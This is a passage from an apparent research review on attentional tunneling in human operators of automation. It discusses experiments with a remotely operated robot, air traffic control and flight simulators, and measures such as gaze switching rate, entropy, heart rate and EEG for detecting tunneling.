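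The best interval also depends heavily on how often events occur and on the penalty for each check. If events were nine times rarer, or the penalty nine times as large, the best interval would be 60 seconds, and the operator who seemed neglectful would be checking optimally. The penalty can easily rise that much for a short time, for example while the operator is steering a vehicle close to an obstacle.

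The example assumes that harm grows steadily with delay, which is rarely true. The Eastern 401 crew could have noticed their descent a minute late with almost no harm, but they noticed it seven seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash. When an event is harmless for 30 seconds and disastrous afterward, the formula does not apply, and the best plan is to check just often enough to catch the event and respond in time. The example also includes only one neglected channel and no alarms, and it assumes that anyone who looks at an event will notice it.

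Few studies compute a standard of this kind. Nobody knows the real rate of very rare events, and in an experiment the participants do not know the rate the experimenter has chosen. The standard also requires c and k to be in the same unit, which would mean deciding how many seconds of work on the main task are worth one second's delay in noticing a failure. The SEEV model avoids some of these difficulties by predicting only how a person should divide their looking time. More often, experimenters tell participants what to do if an event occurs, present the event, and count the people who fail to do it.

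### The robot with a low battery

In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) used this approach in an experiment with a real robot. The 23 participants, all French defense staff from two aerospace institutes, sat in a closed room and operated the robot, a ground vehicle that was outdoors. They saw its surroundings only through a panoramic video at the top of a screen. Smaller panels showed a map, messages, the mission stage, the state of the battery and sensors, and whether the robot was in manual or supervised mode. In supervised mode the robot drove itself, but moving the joystick gave the participant control until they let go.

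The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a black metal object with red stripes. The participant then received a message to take manual control and compare the words on the front and back of the target, which were "OK" and "KO". The participant had to bring the camera within 1.5 meters of the target to read them.

While the participant was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery failure. The robot switched to supervised mode and started back to base by the shortest route. Three things changed on the screen:

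- the battery icon turned from green to orange, and the words "Low battery" appeared below it
- the word "Supervised" flashed twice
- the mission stage changed from "Search target" to "Back to base"

All the alerts were visual, because Dehais and colleagues wanted to study visual attention.

The experimenters had told participants about four possible hazards, explained the signs of each, and had them practice detecting and handling each one once. If the battery ran low, participants were to let the robot return to base immediately, so anyone who kept working on the target after the alert was doing the wrong thing. Many experiments, including the helmet-display study by Van der Burg and colleagues, lack such a standard.

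The 12 control participants had only the alerts to help them. Eight kept trying to identify the target. They said afterward that the robot's behavior had surprised them, but that they had not noticed the battery alert or any of the other changes. The other four noticed the failure quickly and let the robot go.

The remaining 11 participants received a cognitive countermeasure at the moment of the failure. The video disappeared for one second, and an explanation of the robot's behavior took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and ten let the robot return. The other knowingly carried on for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended, because they believed the battery had enough power left.

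If the countermeasure had no effect on noticing, a difference this large between the groups would occur by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time. It is harder to tell which part of the countermeasure mattered, because it removed the video, put a message where the participant was looking, and stopped the robot, and no group received the message without the other two. Removing the video may have been enough to move people's eyes, since nine of the 11 looked away within the first second, before the explanation appeared. Five of them looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission stage and one at the map.

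The two groups also differed in their gaze and heart rate during the failure:

| Average during the failure | Controls | Countermeasure group |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas of interest looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in switching rate from the previous stage | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |

Dehais and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the countermeasure relieved an excessive focus on the video. But by this point most people in the two groups were doing different things. Participants who had let the robot go no longer needed the video and had time to read the panels, while those still driving toward the target had to watch it. Struggling to keep the robot from leaving could also raise heart rate. The control group's averages also include the four people who noticed the failure.

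The experiment also cannot show how much the identification task contributed to the misses, because all 23 participants were busy with it when the battery ran low. An experimenter could find out by triggering the same failure for another group while the robot was still driving itself to the search area.

### Turning outcomes into labels

Dehais and colleagues say that the eight control participants who persisted experienced attentional tunneling. A classifier, such as the one researchers later trained on data from the robot experiment, needs a ground truth label for each period of a recording. A simple scheme would label the eight participants as tunneling from the moment of the alert and everything else as not tunneling.

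This scheme puts the start of tunneling at the alert, because participants could not miss the alert before it appeared. But a participant's attention was probably much the same one second earlier. Over the first three stages of the mission, people in both groups looked at the video steadily more and switched between areas steadily less. This was appropriate during the identification stage, because they needed the video to read the target. The same gaze pattern would therefore get one label before the alert and another after it. A classifier could learn to separate the two periods using something else that changed at the alert, such as the participant's surprise when the robot started to leave.

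The participant who knowingly carried on is hard to label. Their behavior puts them with the eight who persisted, and they might count as tunneling on a goal. But they had seen the alert and made a judgment about the battery, so they were not tunneling if tunneling requires missing the alert. (In an earlier flight simulator experiment by Dehais and others, two of 13 pilots who received a countermeasure also continued a landing that they knew was dangerous.) The right label depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to bring neglected information to someone's attention would not help this participant, but one meant to stop unsafe behavior should respond to them too.

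The label "not tunneling" is also uncertain for the four controls who noticed the alert. They may have been just as absorbed as the others and happened to glance at the battery at the right time.

The evidence that the other eight did not notice the alert comes largely from their own reports. They had learned exactly what to do about a low battery, so admitting they saw the alert would have meant admitting they ignored an instruction. Eye tracking could help check their accounts, but Dehais and colleagues report gaze only as averages for each group. Control participants looked at between four and five areas on average during the failure, so some of them may have looked at a changed indicator without taking it in.

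### Provoking tunneling many times

The robot experiment produced one hit or miss per person. Begault and colleagues wanted a method that would produce many per person. They also point out that crews in flight simulations respond so differently to an event such as an engine failure that the crews are hard to compare.

Their method gives people two tasks on a touchpad and rewards only one. In the visual task, participants watched a sequence of numbers or colors, one per second, and then entered it from memory. Sequences became longer after two correct answers in a row and shorter after a mistake, so the task stayed difficult for everyone. Participants also heard a continuous stream of three-digit call signs through headphones and had to tap a red square whenever they heard their own, "3-9-3".

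Begault and colleagues told participants that both tasks were equally important. But participants heard a pleasant or unpleasant chime after each sequence they entered, saw a running score for the visual task, and wrote the score down after each block. They received no feedback on the call signs. Begault and colleagues expected this difference in feedback to draw people toward the visual task, and defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected.

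In the first experiment, ten people each completed 20 blocks of about 200 seconds, with ten target call signs in each block. They detected 63 percent of the targets. Playing the call signs to only one ear, to separate them from the other sounds, made no significant difference.

Begault and colleagues did not test anyone on the call signs alone, so they had no measured baseline for the drop in detection. They assumed that people would have detected nearly all of the call signs, which is reasonable for clear speech in a soundproof booth. The larger uncertainty is whether the feedback caused the misses, since remembering a sequence while listening for a number is hard even for someone who isn't trying to raise a score.

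Begault and colleagues tried to settle this in a second experiment with six people by removing the call signs from half the blocks. Performance on the visual task did not differ significantly with and without them. They concluded that the feedback had led people to protect the visual task at the expense of the other. However, the difference in the percentage of correct sequences was very close to significance (p = .057), and in so small a sample this is weak evidence that the call signs had no effect. Removing the feedback would have been a more direct test, but neither experiment did that.

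In signal detection theory, a person can miss a signal either because they cannot tell it from the background or because they have become less willing to respond. Begault and colleagues describe the effect of feedback as a shift in willingness. Separating the two explanations requires data on false alarms as well as misses, because people who are merely less willing to respond will also tap less often at the wrong call signs. The researchers collected the false alarm data but did not analyze them.

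Simulations with several simultaneous tasks, like the one in the 2025 dissertation on compelling displays, are a compromise between testing people with one surprise and testing them with hundreds of routine targets. The experimenter can measure neglect of the competing tasks throughout and still observe one response to a surprise. However, performance on the competing tasks may drop because people had too much to do rather than because they tunneled.

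Researchers have also tried to narrow attention through stress. In *Attentional Narrowing*, Prinet and Sarter (2015) exposed seven people to loud noise and high task demand during a visual search in a simplified air traffic control simulation. High demand narrowed the area over which people spread their gaze. Noise had no significant effect, but with seven participants the study could have missed an effect. The narrowing may not be tunneling, since a person with more to do in one part of the screen may be right to look there more.

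### Alerts that people look at but do not take in

Someone who fails to respond to an alert may never have looked at it, or may have looked without taking it in. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, separated these cases in an experiment at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They based their categories on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving something from understanding it and from foreseeing what it will lead to.

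The participants were 26 postgraduate students with no experience as controllers. Each watched a 50-minute recording from an air traffic control simulator and counted the aircraft that entered the airspace, took off and landed. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time in a fixed part of the screen, for ten seconds each, and the students had to record each warning as one of eight types. Before starting, they had to get all 25 questions right in a test on identifying the types, so few failures should be due to not knowing them.

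Li and colleagues found 532 failures, about 11 percent of the warnings if every warning produced usable data. In 328 cases the student never looked at the warning. In 109 cases they looked but did not record it, and in 95 they looked but recorded the wrong type.

In Li (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher of that study, there is a further category for people who respond to an alert without looking directly at it. This can happen because peripheral vision is good at picking up sudden changes. The two sets of categories fit together as follows:

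| | Correct response | Wrong response | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the alert | Correct detection | Misinterpretation | Looked but failed to see |
| Did not look at the alert | Detection by peripheral vision | No category | Ordinary blindness |

The thesis used a more realistic task. Of its 38 participants, 27 held air traffic control qualification certificates and 11 were members of an online simulation network, all with more than a year of simulated experience. For 40 minutes they guided 17 arriving aircraft, watched the weather, and talked by radio to an experienced controller who played the pilots. At least 13 times, the label of an aircraft somewhere on the radar display turned red for five seconds, and the participant had to press a key.

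Because the red labels could appear anywhere, Li could not define a fixed area of interest in advance. A program found the red label in each image, and an OpenAI model that accepts images judged whether the participant's gaze path had crossed it. Experts made the same judgment, and Li corrected the model's answers wherever they disagreed. The experts' judgments depended on an eye tracker with an error of up to one degree, or about a centimeter on the screen, so they could miss a look at the edge of a small label.

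Both studies infer people's awareness from their actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that understanding cannot be observed directly, and rely on the instruction to record every warning. But a student who understood a warning and then forgot to record it, or chose to finish counting first, would be classified as having looked but failed to see.

Some of these students may just have run out of time. Students who looked at a warning but did not record it had, on average, first looked at it later than those who recorded it correctly. These omissions were also more common when one warning directly followed another, so some students may still have been recording the previous warning. Li and colleagues propose cognitive tunneling as the explanation, partly because students blinked less during the warnings they looked at but did not record, but their data do not rule out time pressure.

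None of these categories is the same as tunneling. Not looking at one part of a screen for ten seconds is often sensible, and a wrong answer may come from haste. Someone fixated on one channel of information would probably not look at an alert elsewhere, whereas someone who looks at an alert without taking it in may be fixated on a hypothesis or a goal. This difference matters most when choosing a remedy, because moving an alert into someone's line of sight may help only if they weren't looking at it.

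### Choosing probes and labels

A single probe is closer to a real emergency, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common a failure is. Eight misses among 12 people are compatible with a true miss rate of about 35 to 90 percent. Only repeated probes can reveal differences between individuals. In the touchpad experiment, detection rates varied between people by much more than chance would produce with 50 targets per person in each condition. However, more probes do not make up for a lack of participants, because a sample of ten people is still small even when they hear two thousand call signs.

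Repeated probes also change how often a person should check for them. The students in Hong Kong saw a warning about every 16 seconds. With the invented values from the earlier illustration, a person who expected events that often should check about every three seconds instead of every 20. Someone who neglects such a busy channel is behaving differently from a pilot who stops checking an altimeter that has been steady for an hour. Alerts in Li's thesis came less often, every two or three minutes. An experimenter can also analyze each person's first probe separately, because later ones may no longer surprise them.

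Counting misses requires a time limit, and researchers have chosen different ones. Li and colleagues gave people ten seconds. Li's thesis allowed seven, which covered the five seconds the label was red and two more for late responses. Yet Li and colleagues cite research by Friedman-Berg and others in which controllers needed 10 to 12 seconds to recognize and respond to an alert. Pressing a key is quicker than deciding what to do about two converging aircraft, but some people counted as missing the alert may just have been slow. Ideally, the limit would be the time after which a response is too late to help in the system being supervised.

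Recording response times keeps more information, such as whether a person noticed a problem in one second or nine. It suits supervisors of automation, who usually do notice a problem in the end. People who never respond have no response time, and leaving them out of the average excludes the worst performers. It is better to treat their times as longer than the limit and use methods that allow for this. A slow response can have causes other than tunneling, such as finishing a sentence on the radio.

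Asking people what they noticed is sometimes the only way to identify those who saw an alert and decided not to act on it, like the participant who carried on with the robot. But people forget, and may want to excuse a mistake. They can also infer from the question what the experimenter is interested in, so it works best after the last probe. Gaze recordings cover the whole session and do not depend on memory or honesty, but they show only where a person was looking.

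Using gaze to define the labels creates another problem if the detector also uses gaze. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers to sort warnings into their four categories, and the best were almost perfect at identifying warnings that nobody had looked at. But a failure went into that category only if the student had made no fixations on the warning, and the number of fixations on the warning area was one of the inputs, so the classifiers were largely recovering the definition. Labels based on responses and later reports are a better test of a gaze-based detector, because its inputs do not already contain what it has to predict.

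## Measuring gaze, heart rate and other signals

A missed alarm reveals tunneling only after the fact. To detect tunneling as it happens, researchers need signals they can record continuously without interrupting the operator. Most of this work uses eye trackers.

### From samples to fixations

An eye tracker produces a list of eye positions. The one in the robot experiment took 25 samples a second, each recording the eye's horizontal and vertical angle and whether the tracker had detected the eye. Software then has to sort the samples into fixations and saccades.

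One method is a velocity rule, in which software divides the distance between two consecutive gaze samples by the time between them and compares the resulting speed with a threshold. If gaze moves 0.4 degrees in 40 milliseconds, its speed is 10 degrees per second, which most versions of the rule would treat as part of a fixation. A movement of 6 degrees in the same time gives 150 degrees per second, which the rule classifies as a saccade. The calculation is quick, but researchers disagree about the threshold, and published values range from 1 to 100 degrees per second.

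A dispersion rule uses position instead of speed. Samples belong to the same fixation as long as they stay within a small area, such as a square one degree wide. The rule tolerates some jitter, but when someone steadily follows a moving object, it splits that one look into several fixations as the object drifts out of the square.

Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, combined the two rules in an algorithm developed in Toulouse. It goes through the samples in order:

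1. If the tracker has lost the eye, the algorithm labels the sample a blink and ends any fixation or saccade in progress.
2. Otherwise, it opens a block with that sample and checks the next one. If the next position is less than 1 degree from the block's first position, both horizontally and vertically, it joins the block.
3. If the next position is farther away, the algorithm checks the speed. At 30 degrees per second or less, the sample still joins the block, and the square moves to the new position.
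4. If the sample is both outside the square and faster than that, the algorithm closes the block and labels it by its length.

The eye follows slowly moving objects at up to about 30 degrees per second. The speed limit therefore lets the algorithm treat that kind of following as a fixation, during which the person is taking in information. The labels are as follows:

| Length of block | Label |
|---|---|
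| Under 100 ms | Saccade |
| 100 to 240 ms | Involuntary fixation |
| 240 to 320 ms | Undetermined fixation |
| Over 320 ms | Voluntary fixation |

The 240 and 320 millisecond limits come from a 1989 classification by Graf and Krueger, who held that shorter fixations allow only a quick search and longer ones let a person extract information. "Voluntary" is a misleading name, because the algorithm measures only duration, not intention. Regis and colleagues also note that nobody seems to have validated the classification. At 25 samples a second, durations come in steps of 40 milliseconds, so the undetermined category contains only three possible lengths.

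### What the 2012 test found

Regis and colleagues applied the algorithm to recordings from the robot experiment, in which the battery ran low while participants were busy identifying a target. They had usable data from 11 people in the control group and 11 in the countermeasure group. For each measure, they tested whether the difference between the groups changed over the four stages of the mission:

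| Measure | p value |
|---|---|
| Eye velocity | < 0.01 |
| Time in involuntary fixations | < 0.01 |
| Time in undetermined fixations | < 0.01 |
| Time in voluntary fixations | 0.03 |
| Ratio of fixations to saccades | 0.09 |
| Time in saccades | 0.16 |

During the battery failure, the control group's eyes moved more slowly on average. The groups also differed in the time they spent in involuntary and undetermined fixations. The result for voluntary fixations is less clear, because the paper describes it as not significant in the text but lists p = 0.03 in the table. The table is probably right, since its test statistic (F = 3.20, with 3 and 60 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p value of about 0.03.

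Eye velocity separated the groups but time in saccades did not, which is odd because saccades are the fast movements. Regis and colleagues explain that the algorithm measures how long saccades last but not how fast they are, and that the countermeasure group made larger ones. The tracker's low sampling rate may also have contributed. At 500 degrees per second, the eye covers 10 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so a saccade can begin and end between two samples. The algorithm would then label two fixations with no saccade between them, although the jump would still raise the measured velocity.

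Regis and colleagues treated the whole control group as tunneling, although four of its original 12 members had noticed the failure. The countermeasure may also have affected the other group's eye movements. Comparing the controls who missed the alert with those who noticed it would have been more informative, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large difference.

One control participant's recording shows why timing is difficult. After taking manual control, this person looked around the screen a great deal, then settled into long fixations while working on the target. The pattern did not change noticeably when the battery alert appeared. A detector could use eye movements like these to identify concentration, but it would need other information to identify when that concentration had become a mistake.

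### Counting areas and switches

Eye velocity has the advantage of not depending on what is on the screen. Other gaze measures need a map of the interface, divided into areas of interest. The researchers behind the robot experiment have used two such measures that can run in real time. One is the number of different areas a person has looked at in the last 20 seconds. The other is the switching rate, which they calculate from the last 10.5 seconds:

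switching rate = transitions in the last 10.5 seconds × 60 / 10.5

Suppose a robot operator produces this invented gaze log:

| Time | Gaze moves to |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Video |
| 12 s | Map |
| 13 s | Video |
| 21 s | Battery |
| 22 s | Video, and stays there |

At 30 seconds, the area count covers the period from 10 to 30 seconds. The operator has looked at the video, the map and the battery in that period, so the count is three. The switching rate covers the period from 19.5 to 30 seconds, which includes the move to the battery and the move back. Two transitions in 10.5 seconds is a rate of 11.4 per minute.

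At 34 seconds, the map has dropped out of the 20-second window, so the area count is two. There have been no transitions since 23.5 seconds, so the switching rate is zero. The area count falls to one at 42 seconds, 20 seconds after the operator last looked at the battery. Both measures respond faster when a person starts looking around again, because a single glance at a new area raises them immediately.

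Each transition adds 5.7 per minute to the switching rate, so the rate changes in large steps. A detector with a threshold of 6 per minute would therefore only distinguish two or more transitions from one or none. A longer window would give finer steps but a slower response.

Someone who keeps glancing between the video and the map can have a high switching rate while ignoring the battery. The area count would reveal this because it would stay at two. Both measures could miss a crew like that of Eastern 401, who consulted many sources of information about a single problem.

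The numbers also depend on how the researcher divides the display into areas. Treating the battery and sensor icons as one area instead of two removes any transitions between them. Small errors in the tracker can create transitions that never happened. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026) found in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* that pilots' gaze often seemed to move between a small slip indicator and an area with no instrument. They thought the pilots' gaze may have strayed just over the indicator's border.

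### Gaze entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Researchers use two versions of it to describe how people look around. Stationary gaze entropy depends on how a person's fixations are divided among the areas:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of fixations on area i. The entropy is 2 bits if a pilot divides fixations equally among four areas, about 0.85 bits if 85 percent go to the runway and 5 percent to each of three instruments, and zero if the pilot looks only at the runway.

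Gaze transition entropy depends on how well the current area predicts the next one:

H = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The term p(j|i) is the probability that a fixation on area i will be followed by one on area j. If a pilot always looks at the runway, then the airspeed indicator, then the altimeter, and repeats the cycle, the stationary entropy is 1.58 bits because fixations are evenly divided among three areas. The transition entropy is zero because each fixation determines the next. This may be a good scan, so low transition entropy does not establish that a pilot is tunneling.

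*The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* (Ayala, Zafar and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of entropy in 18 students and graduates of a university aviation program. The participants averaged 64 flight hours, and some had none. Each made 20 landings in Microsoft Flight Simulator on a desktop monitor, ten in light wind and ten in strong wind. In strong wind, stationary entropy fell from 1.7 to 1.5 bits and transition entropy from 1.3 to 1.1. Participants also spent more time looking at the runway and less time looking at the airspeed indicator, the power indicator and the horizon.

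Ayala and colleagues suggest that participants may have been scanning more efficiently, concentrating on what they needed for a harder landing, or may have been failing to monitor their instruments. They recommend interpreting entropy alongside other gaze measures and performance. Performance was worse in strong wind, but the wind itself made landing harder, so the worse performance does not show which explanation is correct.

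Fu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a narrow scan can be good. They had 36 pilots fly a simulated instrument approach to Seattle in poor visibility, and classified 22 approaches as successful based on how well the pilots held their course, height and speed. On the final part of the approach, pilots whose fixations covered a smaller area tended to fly better. Earlier in the approach, successful pilots made 1 percent of their fixations outside the cockpit, compared with 7 percent for the others, who may have been searching for a runway they could not yet see.

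The successful pilots were also more experienced, averaging about 1,900 flight hours compared with 440 for the others. Their compact scans may have been a result of skill more than a cause of success. Either way, a detector that treated every compact scan as tunneling would have raised more alarms about the successful pilots.

### Long looks outside the cockpit

An average over a whole landing can hide a long period of neglect, so Ayala and colleagues also calculated entropy over a sliding window. They first tried a 30-second window, but it was too long to show pilots looking in and out of the cockpit, so they shortened it to ten seconds. They simplified their map from ten areas to two, inside and outside. They defined a "bout" as a period of at least ten seconds in which every fixation was outside.

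In the 2023 study, participants averaged 2.0 bouts per landing in light wind and 2.4 in strong wind. Total time in bouts rose from 35 to 45 seconds. Landings also took longer in strong wind, but this explains only part of the increase, because average time in bouts rose from about 27 percent of average landing time to about 31 percent. The 11 participants without a private pilot's license had more bouts than the seven who had one. Participants seemed to have longer bouts in the early part of landings that failed, but fewer than 2 percent of landings failed, too few for a statistical test.

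Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, repeated the measurement with 24 licensed pilots in a more realistic simulator. Bouts again increased in strong wind, from 1.07 to 1.69 per flight, and total bout time rose from 18 to 28 seconds. But flights also took longer in strong wind, averaging 244 seconds compared with 176 in calm air, so the share of the flight taken up by bouts rose only from about 10 to 11 percent. Most of the apparent increase in tunneling may reflect the extra time, much of which pilots probably spent on the final approach, flying slowly into a headwind and looking ahead at the runway.

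Entropy also changed in the opposite direction from the 2023 study. On the final approach, both kinds of entropy were about 0.2 bits higher in strong wind. Pilots also held their airspeed more accurately in strong wind, perhaps because the headwind gave them more time to check their instruments. Situations labeled "difficult" had different effects on how pilots looked around, so a threshold set in one simulator may not work in another.

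The bout measure's main advantage is that it needs only a rough map. An eye tracker with an error of one or two degrees can confuse neighboring instruments, but it will usually distinguish the panel from the windshield. Bouts are also closer to Wickens's definition than an average is, because they measure an unbroken period of neglect. But the ten-second window is convenient rather than optimal, and the researchers did not test whether pilots missed anything during a bout. Looking at the runway for ten seconds could be sensible in a crosswind but dangerous if airspeed is falling. The 2024 paper calls the behavior "cognitive tunneling", although the measurement is the same.

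### Patterns in the raw gaze signal

Some researchers have looked for signs of tunneling in the gaze signal itself, without dividing it into fixations or assigning it to areas of interest. They treat gaze position over time as an irregular curve and try to characterize its shape.

One property they have studied is self-affinity. A self-affine signal has the same statistical character at different time scales once its height is adjusted, so a few seconds of it, suitably enlarged, resemble a minute. Detrended fluctuation analysis measures this in four steps:

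1. Subtract the average position from every sample, and keep a running total of what remains.
2. Cut the running total into windows of equal length, and fit a straight line to each.
3. Calculate how far the running total typically departs from these lines.
4. Repeat with longer windows to see how quickly the departures grow.

If departures double when the windows become four times as long, the exponent is 0.5, as expected for a series of unrelated values. A larger exponent means movements in one direction tend to persist.

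Berthelot, Mazoyer and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction*, calculated self-affinity for 13 people as they used a modified version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the simulation of several cockpit tasks described earlier. They trained a classifier on these values and called its preliminary results promising for detecting tunneling at different levels of workload. The study does not establish that self-affinity works better than a simple count of transitions.

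Multiscale entropy, which is different from gaze entropy, builds on sample entropy, a measure of how well a short stretch of a signal predicts what comes next. To calculate sample entropy, software finds pairs of short stretches that match within some tolerance, then checks how many still match when each stretch is one sample longer. If 100 pairs match at first and 80 still match afterward, the sample entropy is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. If only 20 still match, it is 1.61. More irregular signals therefore have higher sample entropy.

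To calculate multiscale entropy, the software smooths the signal by averaging neighboring samples in groups of two, then three and so on, finds the sample entropy each time, and adds up the results. Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, pointed out that averaging does not fully remove rapid movements, and when the software then keeps fewer samples, what is left of them can look like slow movements. They replaced the averaging with filters that remove rapid movements more completely.

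Grivel and colleagues tested the measure on 15 people using the same task battery. They added a game to the tracking task to make it more absorbing. Participants had 15 seconds to reach a target score by putting a cursor in scoring zones and pulling a trigger. The researchers labeled a period as tunneling if a participant missed an alarm and did nothing on the secondary tasks for more than 20 seconds. About half the participants did this at least once, for a total of 15 episodes.

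Multiscale entropy of horizontal gaze position was usually higher during tunneling than in normal periods. It fell in four cases with the standard method and in two or three with the new filters, which also produced smaller p values. This rise can be consistent with tunneling making gaze less varied, because multiscale entropy and gaze entropy measure different things. A person who looks only at the tracking task has low gaze entropy because their gaze stays in one area, but their eyes may still make many small, irregular movements as they follow the cursor, which could raise multiscale entropy. If so, multiscale entropy might fall when someone tunnels on a display that does not move.

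A small p value means only that the averages differed, not that the measure would reliably identify tunneling in a new person. The test treated the samples as independent, although some participants contributed several episodes and the same people supplied both normal and tunneling periods. Grivel and colleagues also tried many filter settings, so the smallest p values may partly reflect the choice of settings.

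Sample entropy is also hard to measure from short recordings. Grivel and colleagues found that even for a simple repeating wave, it changed considerably depending on where the recording began and how long it was. A common rule of thumb is to use more than 100 samples when comparing stretches of two samples. If 40 samples a second are averaged in groups of five, collecting 100 averaged values takes 12.5 seconds, and getting a stable result probably takes longer.

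### Heart rate

People's resting heart rates differ, so researchers usually measure changes from a baseline. In the robot experiment, Dehais and colleagues recorded each participant's heart rate during three minutes of sitting quietly, then subtracted the average from that period from the average for each stage of the mission. Someone who goes from 60 beats per minute at rest to 72 during a task scores 12, while someone who goes from 80 to 85 scores 5. This corrects for differences in resting heart rate, but not for how strongly each person's heart reacts.

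Dehais and colleagues suggest that the countermeasure group's lower heart rate during the battery failure reflected less stress and effort. They consider heart rate useful for analyzing an experiment afterward, but doubt its value for predicting behavior in real time. Emotion affects heart rate, it varies a great deal between people, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. The 10.5-second window used for switching rate contains only about 12 beats at 70 beats per minute, and breathing alone can noticeably change the average over so few beats.

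Heart rate may show that an operator is working hard, but not what they are working on, and better sensors would not change that. A pilot who is dealing correctly with an engine fire will probably have a raised heart rate, as will one who is fixated on a minor fault and has not noticed the fire.

### Pupil size and brain signals

The pupil widens slightly with mental effort, usually within a second or two. An eye tracker can measure this without extra equipment, but light has a much larger effect on the pupil than effort does. When a pilot looks from a dark panel to a bright sky, their pupils shrink however hard they are thinking. The measured pupil size can also be wrong when the camera views the eye at an angle.

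Fu and colleagues compared pupil size with a baseline they recorded during calibration, before the approach began. Pupil size was not among the measures they found to be related to performance on the final approach, which concerned where pilots looked and how their eyes moved. They did not measure tunneling, so pupil size could still be linked to it, but their results give little reason to prefer pupil size to gaze.

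Blinking is similarly ambiguous. Pilots in the 2024 study by Ayala and colleagues blinked slightly less in strong wind, 0.37 times per second instead of 0.39. Their blink rate varied far more with the phase of flight, from 0.25 per second while flying parallel to the runway to 0.62 on the next leg. A detector would need the phase of flight as an input before it could use so small a change.

Brain signals could help show whether a person has noticed a sound, which gaze cannot. Electroencephalography, or EEG, records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a sound that matters to them, the recording typically shows a wave about 300 milliseconds later. The wave is weaker or absent when they do not notice the sound. In principle, this could reveal that a crew had not registered a chime like the one on Eastern 401. However, the wave is small compared with the electrical noise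 from eye and muscle movements. Researchers often average the recordings from many sounds to see it, but a crew in an emergency may hear the important sound only once.

Less evidence connects continuous brain activity with tunneling in particular. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, observe that most research on predicting performance has focused on mental workload, which is still hard to define in measurable terms after decades of work. Even a reliable workload signal would not distinguish useful concentration from tunneling. Grivel and colleagues note that EEG and heart signals have been proposed as markers of missed visual changes, but they chose eye tracking partly because operators accept it more readily than electrodes.

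### Choosing a signal

The signals differ in whether they need a map of the interface, how quickly they respond, and what else affects them. The response times below are approximate, and those for eye movements, heart rate and brain signals depend on how much the researcher averages the data.

| Signal | Needs a map? | Response time | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye velocity and fixation length | No | Seconds | Moving displays, reading, tracker speed |
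| Switching rate | Yes | Up to 10.5 s to fall | Task demands, borders between areas |
| Area count | Yes | Up to 20 s to fall | Task demands, number of areas drawn |
| Gaze entropy | Yes | 10 s or more | Skill, phase of flight, efficient scanning |
| Bouts | Inside and outside only | 10 s | Wind, visibility, length of flight |
| Self-affinity and multiscale entropy | No | Probably tens of seconds | Movement on the display, analysis settings |
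| Heart rate | No | Seconds to a minute | Effort, stress, emotion, breathing |
| Pupil size | No | 1 to 2 s | Light, viewing angle, effort, emotion |
| Brain signals | No | Under 1 s for one event, longer with averaging | Eye and muscle movement, fatigue |

A map is fairly easy to make for a cockpit, where instruments stay in the same place. It is harder to make for a screen on which windows open and labels move, as in Li's air traffic control experiment. Some signals need no map, but they cannot show which information the person is neglecting.

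The acceptable delay depends on the system being supervised. The trouble on Eastern 401 developed over several minutes, so a measure that took 20 seconds to respond could still have left time to recover. The same measure would have been too slow for the pilots who pushed the nose down through ten seconds of "terrain" alerts.

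## Training a classifier to recognize tunneling

A fast heartbeat, a low switching rate and a long look at one display can each have several causes, so researchers use a classifier to combine such signals into a single output, often a number from 0 (not tunneling) to 1 (tunneling). Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator-Automation Interactions*, built the detector that gave this subject its name, using recordings from the robot experiment, in which the battery ran low while participants were steering toward a target. Members of the same team had already tried writing the rules by hand, and the trained detector shares a weakness with those rules.

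### Rules written by hand

Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier (2011), in *Towards human operator 'state' assessment*, used fuzzy logic to estimate a robot operator's state from gaze position and heart rate. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true rather than only true or false. Suppose a rule applies when someone has looked at "few" areas of the screen. A sharp limit of three would count three areas as "few" but not four, while a fuzzy rule might count three as "few" to a degree of 0.6 and four to a degree of 0.3. Fuzzy logic suited the problem because nobody had a mathematical model of tunneling, but researchers could describe in ordinary language what they expected it to look like.

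Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe how the rules worked. They started from five measurements:

- the share of time spent looking at the video
- the number of areas looked at
- the number of switches between areas
- heart rate
- the standard deviation of heart rate

One set of rules combined these into two values, called focus and cardiac stress. A second set combined those values into a tunneling level of low, medium or high.

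Tessier and Dehais show the results for two participants. The experimenters had judged that one tunneled and the other understood what the robot was doing. Both people's levels rose from low to high while they were steering, before the battery alarm. The level of the person who tunneled stayed high until the end of the mission. The other person's also stayed high after the alarm, then fell to low within about ten seconds once they had stopped competing with the robot for control.

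Tessier and Dehais consider both results consistent with what the participants did. That is fair for the end of the mission, when the two levels differed. But the two levels were the same when the alarm occurred, so an experimenter could not have used the output to predict which of the two people would miss the alarm.

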